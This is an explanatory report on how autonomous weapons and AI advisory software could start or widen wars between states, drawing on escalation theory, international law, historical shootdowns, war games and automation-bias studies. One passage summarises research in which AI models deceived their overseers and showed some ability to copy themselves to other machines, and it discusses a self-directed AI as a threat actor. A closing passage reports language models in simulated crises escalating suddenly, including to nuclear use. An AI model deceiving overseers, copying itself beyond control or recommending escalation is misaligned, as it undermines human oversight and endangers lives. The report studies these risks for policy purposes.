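# Preventing autonomous machines from escalating into armed conflict: principles and institutions

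## Autonomy, escalation and the line between an incident and a war

Keeping autonomous machines from starting or widening wars is partly a matter of arms control and partly one of AI governance. Work on the problem covers weapons that can fire without a human order, software that advises commanders, and the rules, agreements and lines of communication that states might use to contain incidents caused by such systems. Most of this work concerns war between states. A smaller part concerns whether an advanced AI system could itself become an adversary of human beings.

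Suppose a navy sends an armed, uncrewed vessel to patrol waters that a neighbouring state also claims. At night, one of the neighbour's patrol boats approaches fast on a converging course. The vessel's software classifies the boat as an attacker and opens fire, killing two sailors. No officer ashore gave the order, and neither government wanted a fight. The government that sent the vessel learns what happened when its neighbour protests.

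Whether the vessel counts as autonomous depends on what the people ashore had to do before it could shoot. Military writers speak of a human "in the loop" when the machine may propose a target but a person must approve each attack. A human is "on the loop" when the machine selects targets and fires by itself while someone watches and can call it off. A human is "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene once the machine is running. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, so the term covers the vessel with or without a supervisor. The difference may be small at sea at night, because a supervisor with a few seconds to act, a poor picture and a weak radio link has little practical chance of stopping an attack.

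The loop vocabulary also leaves out ways of controlling a weapon other than supervision. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), traces the core problem to the weapon being triggered by its surroundings, so that the person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The study describes supervision and the power to intervene as only one way of keeping control. A navy can also restrict the vessel itself, by limiting its types of target, area and hours of operation, and by building in a way to switch it off. Or it can control the environment, for instance by using the vessel only where there are no civilians. An unsupervised vessel with orders to engage only incoming missiles within a small area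 of ocean might be safer than a closely supervised one without such limits.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

The shooting is an incident, but it becomes an escalation if somebody takes it as one. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a study from the US research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The two sides may disagree about where the threshold lies, and sometimes a government does not know its own until an event forces it to decide.

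States often escalate on purpose. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to gain a decisive advantage in a stalemate, and this brought the United States into the war against it. A state may also escalate to send a signal, either to warn the other side or to punish it for something it did. *Dangerous Thresholds* gives deterrence as the remedy in both cases, which means persuading the opponent that escalating will do it more harm than good or will fail.

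Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately takes an action without expecting the other to see it as escalatory. Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. New kinds of weapons seem especially likely to be misread in this way because neither side has had much chance to learn how the other views them.

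Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act. For example, a crew might bomb the wrong target or stray over a border, or a soldier might fire against orders. *Understanding Escalation*, a later RAND study (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), gives a weapon malfunction as an example.

If a faulty sensor misidentified a patrol boat as an attacking missile craft, the uncrewed vessel's case is one of accidental escalation. If the software worked as designed and the patrol boat fitted its target profile, the case looks more like inadvertent escalation, because officers deliberately sent the vessel out with those settings and misjudged how the neighbour would experience the patrol.

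Accidental and inadvertent escalation require different remedies. To prevent accidents, *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends discipline within one's own forces, through sound rules of engagement, training, exercises and effective command. To prevent inadvertent escalation, it recommends finding out where the opponent's thresholds lie and stating one's own. Even a navy that had tested its vessel thoroughly could cross a threshold that its neighbour had never announced.

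Mazarr and colleagues mostly set aside accidental escalation because, they argue, avoiding it depends less on understanding the enemy than on preventing the accident. That is reasonable as long as accidents are occasional human slips, but less so for a weapon whose user cannot foresee the particular target even when everything works. It is then hard to separate the engineering question of whether the weapon will fire from the political question of what the adversary will think if it does.

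The neighbour cannot see inside the vessel. According to Mazarr and colleagues, a state that sees an important threshold crossed will probably assume the other side meant to cross it, especially during a war or an intense crisis. Its own response will probably be deliberate, so an episode that begins by accident can continue as policy, and most of the danger lies in that second stage.

The danger may be smaller than it sounds. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observes that truly inadvertent wars, those that break out without policymakers' authorisation, have been rare (CNAS, 2024). Leaders who do not want a war usually find a way to avoid one. This is good evidence against assuming that every malfunction will start a war. It is weaker evidence of how leaders would behave if machines caused such incidents often, or several at once, because history offers few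 such cases.

### What the law counts as force, armed attack and armed conflict

International law applies three separate tests to an event like this, and in none of them is the decisive word "war".

The lowest threshold under the UN Charter is the use of force. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, as does customary law. The target need not be large. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to three that the United States had breached this customary duty through acts that included attacks on patrol boats at Puerto Sandino on 28 and 30 March 1984. Those attacks were planned, however, and how the rule applies to a malfunction is disputed.

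Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself by force if an armed attack occurs. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force amount to an armed attack. A state that has suffered a lesser use of force can protest and claim reparation, but it does not gain a right to strike back in self-defence. The Charter does not specify how many deaths or sunken boats make an incident an armed attack, so lawyers and hawks in the injured state have room to argue that it was one.

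A third test, armed conflict, determines whether the law of war applies. The ICRC's *How Is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024) defines an armed conflict between states as any resort to armed force by one against another, however short the fighting and however few the casualties. The drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions chose the term because a government can always claim that its hostile act was a police action or self-defence rather than war. Because the threshold is low, the two states in the example could be in an armed conflict for ten minutes, with legal duties towards any wounded or captured sailors, although neither has suffered an armed attack in the Charter's sense.

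According to the ICRC, only acts attributable to a state can begin such a conflict, which would include the conduct of a navy but not that of a private owner acting independently. It also says that not every use of force at sea qualifies. If a coast guard tries to board a foreign state's vessel over a suspected fishing violation and meets resistance, that may not begin an armed conflict. Experts generally accept that a cyber operation with physical effects like those of a conventional attack would begin one, but they have not settled whether an operation that merely disables digital infrastructure would. This uncertainty could matter for AI agents because they can do damage without firing a weapon. These are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. No central authority decides whether an armed conflict exists, so each government makes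 its own assessment at a time when the two governments are least likely to agree.

Two bodies of law underlie these tests. The law on resort to force, which comes largely from the UN Charter, governs when a state may fight and is meant to keep peace between states. International humanitarian law governs how the parties must fight once a conflict has begun, and it protects victims regardless of who started the conflict or why. The ICRC insists on keeping the two bodies of law separate, so that a soldier of the aggressor gets the same medical care as anyone else.

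Because of this separation, a weapon can comply with humanitarian law and still start a war. If the uncrewed vessel distinguishes perfectly between warships and fishing boats, hits only the armed patrol boat and harms no civilian, it has met the rules on targeting, but the attack may still bring two governments close to war. The main international talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, work within humanitarian law. Measures agreed there may reduce the risk of escalation, but often as a by-product. A limit on where and for how long a weapon may operate protects civilians and also makes a chance meeting with a foreign patrol less likely. A requirement to recognise civilians accurately does much less to reduce the risk of escalation.

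### Weapons, advisers and AI systems with aims of their own

The vessel is an autonomous weapon. Its navy chose the mission, and the vessel carried out the shooting. The risk of escalation comes from how quickly and unpredictably it fires, and from what the other side concludes.

A system that advises commanders sorts intelligence, estimates what an opponent is about to do, or drafts courses of action, and leaves the decision to a human. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy includes projects for both combat and advisory systems. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Swarm Forge is to find and test tactics for fighting with and against autonomous drone swarms, while Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. Advisory systems keep a human in the loop by design, but that human may be approving a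 course of action that the software framed, based on information that the software assembled. After the shooting in the example, the neighbour's admiral might get the first warning of a wider attack from such a system.

Both of these concern war between states, whereas an AI system that pursued its own aims would be in conflict with humans. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a powerful AI outside human control as a new class of threat actor. Defence planning assumes human opponents, whether or not they work for a state. A self-directed AI system would have other motives, and it might be impossible to deter or threaten. The paper's evidence is research in which models deceived their overseers, outdid people at persuasion and showed some potential to copy themselves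 to other machines. These results are far short of war, and the argument depends on such abilities being combined and greatly scaled up.

Self-directed AI systems are worth treating separately from the start, because the usual tools may not work on them. Deterrence, the standard answer to deliberate escalation, assumes an adversary with something to lose. A hotline between capitals works because both governments can answer it and usually want to avoid a war. The legal definition of an armed conflict between states requires a state on each side. *Dangerous Thresholds* called it almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons". The uncrewed vessel makes that claim somewhat harder to defend, and a self-directed AI system would make it false.

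### Principles, norms, confidence-building measures and treaties

Proposals for preventing escalation take several forms, which bind states to very different degrees. One form is the principle, a general statement of what ought to hold. Boulanin and colleagues cite one of the eleven principles that government experts affirmed in Geneva in 2019, which says that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Almost any state can accept this, partly because it does not specify what anyone has to do in a particular encounter at sea.

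A norm is an expectation, written or unwritten, that states have of each other's conduct and mostly meet. One example would be an expectation among navies that armed uncrewed vessels keep a certain distance from foreign patrols. A breach would have political consequences even if it had no legal ones. A confidence-building measure lowers the risk that states will misread each other's actions, without limiting the weapons themselves. It might be advance notice of a patrol, a code of conduct for encounters, or an agreed hotline on which one government can tell another that a vessel fired without orders, though the other government would still have to believe it.

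A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states which consent to it. It could ban the vessel, or restrict its targets and area of operation. It takes the longest to negotiate, and the states most interested in the weapon can decline to join. The categories also overlap in practice. Diplomats like the word "instrument" because it can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the 128 member countries at the Geneva talks in November 2026 agreed to keep working until 2028 on an instrument whose rules could be binding or optional.

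### Military autonomy in late 2026

While the talks continue, reports are growing that armed forces are already testing, integrating and deploying autonomous weapons, according to a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026). Campaigners also say that such weapons have been tested or used in Ukraine and Gaza. These claims come from organisations that want a ban, and they do not establish how many such weapons are in use. Firmer numbers exist for drones in general. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but this figure does not separate drones that choose their own targets from those that a pilot steers.

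On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. It would be the twelfth US combatant command. The Pentagon wants to launch it by October 2027 but needs the approval of Congress (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'*). Until then, Project Agincourt will bring military operators, engineers and companies together in rapid development cycles. The department intends to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

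## How weapons that fire without a human order can start or widen a war

If an armed, uncrewed vessel killed two foreign sailors, the incident might go no further, since most incidents do not escalate. Writers on autonomous weapons describe five ways such an incident could start or widen a war. The weapon may misidentify its target. The other side's automated weapons may return fire before anyone can stop them. Leaders may have too little time to think, or they may mistake an unintended attack for a deliberate message. A government may also have sent the weapon somewhere it would never have risked a crew. A single episode can involve several of these, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

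### Misidentification

A weapon that selects its own targets compares what its sensors pick up with a stored description, such as a radar signature, a heat source or a pattern of speed and heading, and fires if the match is close enough. Accepting looser matches lets fewer attackers through, but it also means the weapon will hit some fishing boats. In peacetime nearly everything that a patrolling weapon meets is harmless, so even with a tiny error rate, most of its alarms can be false.

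Suppose a fleet of armed uncrewed vessels has 200 encounters a day with foreign craft, and its software wrongly classifies one harmless craft in 100,000 as hostile. That is 73,000 encounters and an expected 0.73 false hostile readings a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.73), or about 52%. If a real attack comes once in ten years, false readings outnumber true ones by about seven to one. Getting the yearly chance of a false reading below 1% would require software that errs no more than about once in seven million encounters.

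The navy would have trouble proving even the weaker figure. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in 100,000, it needs roughly 300,000 encounters in a row without a false reading, which takes about four years at 200 a day. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because every vessel runs the same software. An odd sea state or a bad update could cause the same mistake across the fleet on the same afternoon. For the same average error rate, this clustering makes years without errors more common, but it also makes several vessels more likely to open fire at once. A neighbouring country would find it much harder to accept several shootings in an hour as a fault than a single one.

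These figures count false readings, which don't necessarily lead to war. If one in twenty led to a military reply, this fleet would provoke a reply about every 27 years. Nobody knows the real fraction, but past misidentifications give some idea of what tends to follow.

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain had only minutes to decide, and he gave the order to fire.

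During the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the system misidentified them as missiles. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after the system classified it as an anti-radar missile. On 2 April, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had been taught to trust the software. The operators were in or on the loop, but they had very little time and no strong reason to doubt what the screen showed.

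None of the three shootdowns started a war. The two in 2003 killed British and American airmen on the same side as the Patriot crews, so there was no adversary to retaliate. Iran was an adversary, but it took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. Misidentification alone has often killed people without widening a conflict. It is more worrying when something else quickly follows.

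### Two automated systems reacting to each other

The neighbour's navy may also have automated weapons nearby that are set to return fire. Both sides' software could then work as designed and still produce a battle. Rival navies do not test their control software against each other's, so neither can know in advance how the two systems will interact.

A second illustration shows how much the size of an exchange can depend on how the weapons are set to return fire. If each shot draws an average of m automated shots in reply, the first shot draws m replies, those draw m² more, and so on. The expected total is 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1−m) when m is below 1. At m = 0.5 the exchange averages two shots, and at m = 0.9 it averages ten. If m is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. At m = 1.5, with five seconds per round of replies, the two sides will have fired an average of about 390 shots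 after one minute, about 130 of them in the twelfth round.

The two navies would probably have different settings. If one navy's weapons answer each shot with 1.5 shots and the other's with 0.6, a full cycle multiplies the firing by 0.9, and the exchange dies out. If the second navy raises its setting from 0.6 to 0.8, the multiplier becomes 1.2 and the exchange grows. Neither navy can tell from its own setting alone whether an exchange would grow or die out. The model is crude. Real vessels miss, sink and run out of ammunition, which limits the growth, though the limit may still be high.

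The usual analogy comes from financial markets. According to US regulators, on 6 May 2010 a large investor's automated program began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program tied its pace to the volume of trading and ignored the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. During the day, the Dow Jones index fell by about a thousand points, much of it within minutes. A safeguard at the futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Economists still disagree about how much the one seller mattered, but hardly anyone thinks the programs' designers intended the result.

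Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, drew on this "flash crash" for his idea of a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate faster than people can intervene. Michael Horowitz and Scharre, writing for CNAS (2021), warned that AI systems could endanger international stability even when they work properly, if the pace of combat forces commanders to hand control to machines. They found the same worry among Chinese scholars, who call that point a battlefield "singularity", and among Americans, some of whom use the term "hyperwar".

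The most influential academic version of this case is Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). It argues that such weapons will spread easily and are likely to increase both the risk of escalation and crisis instability, the condition in which each side has reason to strike before the other does. It therefore defends human control on strategic grounds as well as legal and ethical ones. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* warns that small, stealthy or low-flying weapons, especially in swarms, are hard to detect and could make a disarming surprise attack on nuclear forces possible. A government that believed its nuclear weapons or command posts were exposed would have a reason to act early, even if the weapons threatening them were conventional.

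The 2010 flash crash supports only part of the argument that autonomous weapons could start a "flash war". It shows that programs can interact in ways their designers did not foresee, and that a short pause can break the cycle. But a stock exchange can halt all its traders at once, and after the crash the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades. No comparable body can halt two opposing navies, and the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed. In other ways, runaway escalation is less likely in war than in a market, because trading programs all respond to one price that moves in milliseconds, while warships have to be within range of each other. The crash makes a flash war easier to imagine, but it is very weak evidence of how likely one is.

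The most extreme version is a fictional scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). States replace most of their soldiers with drones and write their red lines directly into the drones' software. Leaders tighten the settings during negotiations to look tough. A small violation then triggers an excessive automated reply, which crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and the exchange grows into a global war. The scenario is not evidence of how likely such a war is, but it illustrates why a government may find even a working off switch politically hard to use: leaders who try to turn the system off look weak to their own public.

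### Lost time for decision

The speed of autonomous weapons can also be dangerous when only humans decide to fire. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), considers a confrontation between the United States and Russia. A government facing weapons that can act at machine speed will fear a sudden and possibly decisive attack, which puts it under pressure to strike first. Once fighting has begun, the fear of losing just as quickly could push it to escalate, conceivably to nuclear use. Leaders would also have less time to exchange messages or look for a way to end the confrontation.

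Laird borrows the political scientist Alexander George's observation that commanders and political leaders need different things in a crisis. Commanders want to act faster than the enemy can respond, while political leaders want to keep control of events, which requires giving the enemy time to think. Acting faster than the enemy could respond worked well against Iraq and Serbia, but against a state with nuclear weapons it may rush the enemy's decision about whether to use them.

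A false alarm shows why having a few minutes to judge a warning can matter. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He doubted that a first strike would consist of five missiles, he knew that the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches, so he reported a malfunction. It later emerged that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

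Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. His case is more useful as a comparison with the Patriot crews. Petrov had some minutes to decide, and he could judge the warning against a second sensor and his own idea of how a real attack would look. The Patriot crews had less time and little other information. A rule that gives a supervisor another thirty seconds but no independent information may achieve very little.

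Fast fighting does not necessarily force governments to decide quickly. Two groups of uncrewed vessels might finish a fight in a minute, but the governments that own them can take a week to decide how to respond, as long as waiting does them no harm. Waiting becomes dangerous when leaders think they will lose the means to respond. According to Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the effect of AI on stability between nuclear powers will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that is sure its nuclear-armed submarines would survive an attack does not have to act on an ambiguous warning. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more pessimistic about what leaders will decide. It predicts that governments will never delegate a nuclear launch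 to machines, but it lists machine speed, arms racing and miscalculation among the ways AI already makes people more likely to choose war.

### Force that signals an intent nobody had

Governments in a crisis communicate partly through their forces, for example by pulling a fleet back thirty miles or holding fire for a night. People already misread these signals often. Autonomous weapons add to the problem because they may do something that looks like a signal when nobody sent one, and they may fail to recognise a real one.

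According to Laird, if one side slows its operations to make room for diplomacy, weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opening might press the attack. They might also respond to a show of resolve as if it were preparation for an assault. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, notes that developers often build these systems to decide quickly and seize opportunities, which makes them more likely to escalate where a person would leave things as they are.

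Laird imagines a war in the Baltic around 2030 in which NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to help drive out a Russian invasion force. NATO intends the attack as part of a conventional campaign. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same radars and command networks, so Moscow might conclude that NATO had begun to disable its nuclear forces and consider using them while it still could. Precision missiles already create this risk. Swarms would increase it to the extent that Russia thought them more effective than missiles.

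On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and Poland asked its allies for formal consultations. Polish ministers called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had planned no strikes on Poland, and President Trump suggested the incursion might have been a mistake. Drones of this kind generally fly preset routes and do not choose targets, so the incident did not test autonomous weapons. But governments that had seen the same wreckage disagreed publicly about whether the incursion was intentional. They had less evidence of intent because the drones carried no crew who could be questioned or heard on the radio.

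*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the fullest attempt to study such misreadings, a RAND war game. Its players fought out a future crisis in East Asia in which China faced the United States and its allies, including Japan, and AI and autonomous systems were in wide use. China left many decisions to machines but kept people aboard its ships and submarines, while the United States and Japan had people make the decisions and put mostly machines at the front.

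In 2020 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, published an account of the wargame's moves. The United States opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's AI decision-support system, to little effect. The United States and Japan then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. Next, on the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, a move whose purpose the American players could not understand. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.

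No one had died until the United States and Japan decided that China had gone too far and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. China answered with a large missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew after taking damage and casualties. China declared victory and the game ended, although the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

Wong and colleagues report that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The sequence of moves points at least as much to misread intent, which took longer to have an effect. A machine had recommended a blockade that made no sense to the people facing it. The Chinese side may also have thought that sinking and shooting down uncrewed craft carried little risk, while its opponents were losing patience. People then deliberately chose to sink the submarine. This was only one game, and its players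 had to imagine the behavior of forces that neither country had yet fielded on that scale. Within those limits, it supports the worry about misread intent better than it supports the idea of a flash war.

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND also concluded from the game that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the fire, because people can stop and the loss of a machine hurts less. The worst arrangement is for machines to decide while people are exposed. But in the game, the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China, which largely determined when the conflict would escalate, so a commander may well prefer the more dangerous one.

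Some players in the game changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to show resolve. The idea resembles a tripwire, in that a government announces that its weapons will fire on anything that crosses a line, with no official involved who might back down. Sacks analyzes an autonomous naval blockade and finds it most stable when the weapons reliably do what the defender has announced and the attacker knows they will. If the weapons are unpredictable and the warning has not reached the attacker, neither side knows what will happen if the attacker crosses the line. The game offered little evidence that the tactic works, since China did not visibly respond to the switch to full autonomy near the Senkakus.

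### Readier use of force when no crew is at risk

This pathway concerns how often governments bring weapons into contact, whereas the others begin once contact has occurred. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with machines makes war easier to accept at home and therefore easier to start. They add that a weaker defender who cannot inflict casualties on an army of machines may turn to terrorism or other irregular attacks to deter the state that owns the machines. Sacks likewise expects lower casualties to weaken the political barriers to escalatory operations.

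The main counter-evidence comes from political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg's research on drones. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022) uses such cases in *Wargame of Drones* to develop a theory of "remote-controlled restraint", which holds that losing a machine creates less need to weaken the enemy and provokes less anger than losing a crew, so the response is milder.

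One pair of cases proves little, because a combat jet and a stray drone differ in more ways than whether they carry a crew. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played a US planning cell and had thirty minutes to recommend a response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a similar aircraft with a crew of four, all of whom had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

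None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crewed aircraft did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. They joked about the loss, and one agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Among the teams that lost a crew, an Army colonel announced that the gloves were off, and two teams wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three teams would have chosen strikes anyway, there was a one in 35 chance that they would be the three that had lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical proof from only seven teams. In his survey experiment, 158 US officers on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

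Events since 2015 fit the theory fairly well. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". But the experiments have clear limits. All the participants were on the American side, nearly all had military rather than political careers, and no live opponent reacted to their choices. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could exhaust a government's patience, roughly as happened in the RAND game before the submarine sank. He also reports that players in another war game were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expected less retaliation.

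Drones may therefore make incidents more frequent and each incident less dangerous. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report on a talk about Lin-Greenberg's later book, summarizes his overall view as more confrontations, but generally at lower intensity. Whether the total risk rises depends on the size of each effect, and nobody has measured either. For example, if uncrewed patrols tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance that any one of them escalates, the risk would go up by half.

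These experiments have a more basic limit as evidence about autonomous weapons, because they used remotely piloted aircraft and the drone was always the target. In the case of the two dead sailors, the machine fired and the neighbour lost people. On Lin-Greenberg's evidence, that puts the neighbour in the position of the three teams that chose to strike. If the neighbour did no more than sink the vessel, the first navy would have lost only a machine and might not retaliate. But the neighbour would have to accept the sinking of an uncrewed vessel as a sufficient response to two deaths.

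### No war has started this way yet

No autonomous weapon is known to have started a war between states, and some researchers think the field's claims go beyond its evidence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of hype, especially among technologists, about how far military AI will transform deterrence. *Algorithmic Stability* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, treats flash wars as one of several little-tested predictions. Horowitz also thinks the evidence is at an early stage and suggests that leaders who fear what AI might do could become more cautious.

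Past incidents have not led to war, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Fifty serious incidents without a war would show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of war per incident was below about 6%. The public record contains hardly any incidents in which a weapon chose its own target and killed another state's personnel in peacetime, so it sets no useful limit on the risk from those. In the older incidents, there were always people between the machine's error and the next decision. Those incidents show that crises with slow human stages usually end well, but the dispute is about crises without them. Armed forces do have selfish reasons to keep some human stages. The Arms Control Association points out that fast autonomous weapons could kill their own side's troops at a rate no human error could match, which gives commanders an incentive to keep a person in the chain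 as a fail-safe.

A stronger reply is that a tired or frightened crew can also fire on an airliner by mistake, while software does not panic. The *Vincennes* is the best case for this view, because the ship's computer had recorded the aircraft climbing while the crew convinced themselves it was diving. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that military AI is unpredictable as well as fast, and cites simulations in which language models playing national leaders escalated suddenly. But checking an aircraft's altitude doesn't require a language model, and automation probably does reduce mistakes in such narrow tasks.

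Software can help prevent mistaken attacks without being allowed to fire. A navy could have software block or flag a shot when an aircraft is climbing and transmitting a civilian code, as Flight 655 was, and still require a person to order every attack. Such a system would have given the captain of the *Vincennes* a reason to stop. It would not help a commander who wants autonomy for speed rather than for fewer errors, because people are too slow to stop a salvo of missiles.

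## How AI advice can push commanders towards escalation

A rule that a person must order every attack does not govern how that person learns what is happening. Suppose the neighbour's admiral has ten minutes to respond after the uncrewed vessel has killed two of his sailors. His decision-support software has processed thousands of radar tracks, radio intercepts and satellite images, and it shows him twelve of them. It rates a wider attack as likely because three more armed vessels have left port. It lists four responses, and the top-ranked one is to strike those vessels before they come within range. Nothing on the screen contradicts the warning, and he approves the strike.

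The advice could have gone wrong at any stage. The filter may have dropped a report that three vessels leave that port every Tuesday. The list of options may have left out telephoning the other navy. The ranking may have measured the chance of sinking the vessels but not how the other government would respond. The commander also takes a personal risk if he refuses the advice, because if he waits and an attack comes, an inquiry will find that the computer warned him.

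Armed forces already use such software in war. The US military's Maven Smart System combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. Far fewer people therefore look at the evidence before it reaches the commander. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. The Pentagon's wider plan for linking its forces' data relies on AI to organise and analyse the data, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that the plan extends to nuclear command, control and communications.

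### Why people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

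People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to people with a little knowledge of AI being overconfident in it. The differences are modest, though, and a changed answer does not necessarily show bias, because the figures include both people who gave in to bad advice and people who accepted good advice.

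The experiment probably also overstates how well people would judge in the admiral's position, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the admiral's first account of events comes from the software.

A system's good record can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a system get several hundred routine judgements right has little reason to examine the next one closely. But its record on routine judgements, such as those about fishing boats, is weak evidence of how well it recognises a surprise attack.

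### The first war games with language models

Deferring to software leads to escalation only if the software recommends escalating. To study what AI systems recommend, researchers have mainly put large language models, the systems behind chatbots, into simulated crises.

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera and colleagues (2024). Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, made decisions for invented nations in a game, and another model worked out the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five showed statistically significant escalation early in the game, and some of it was sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

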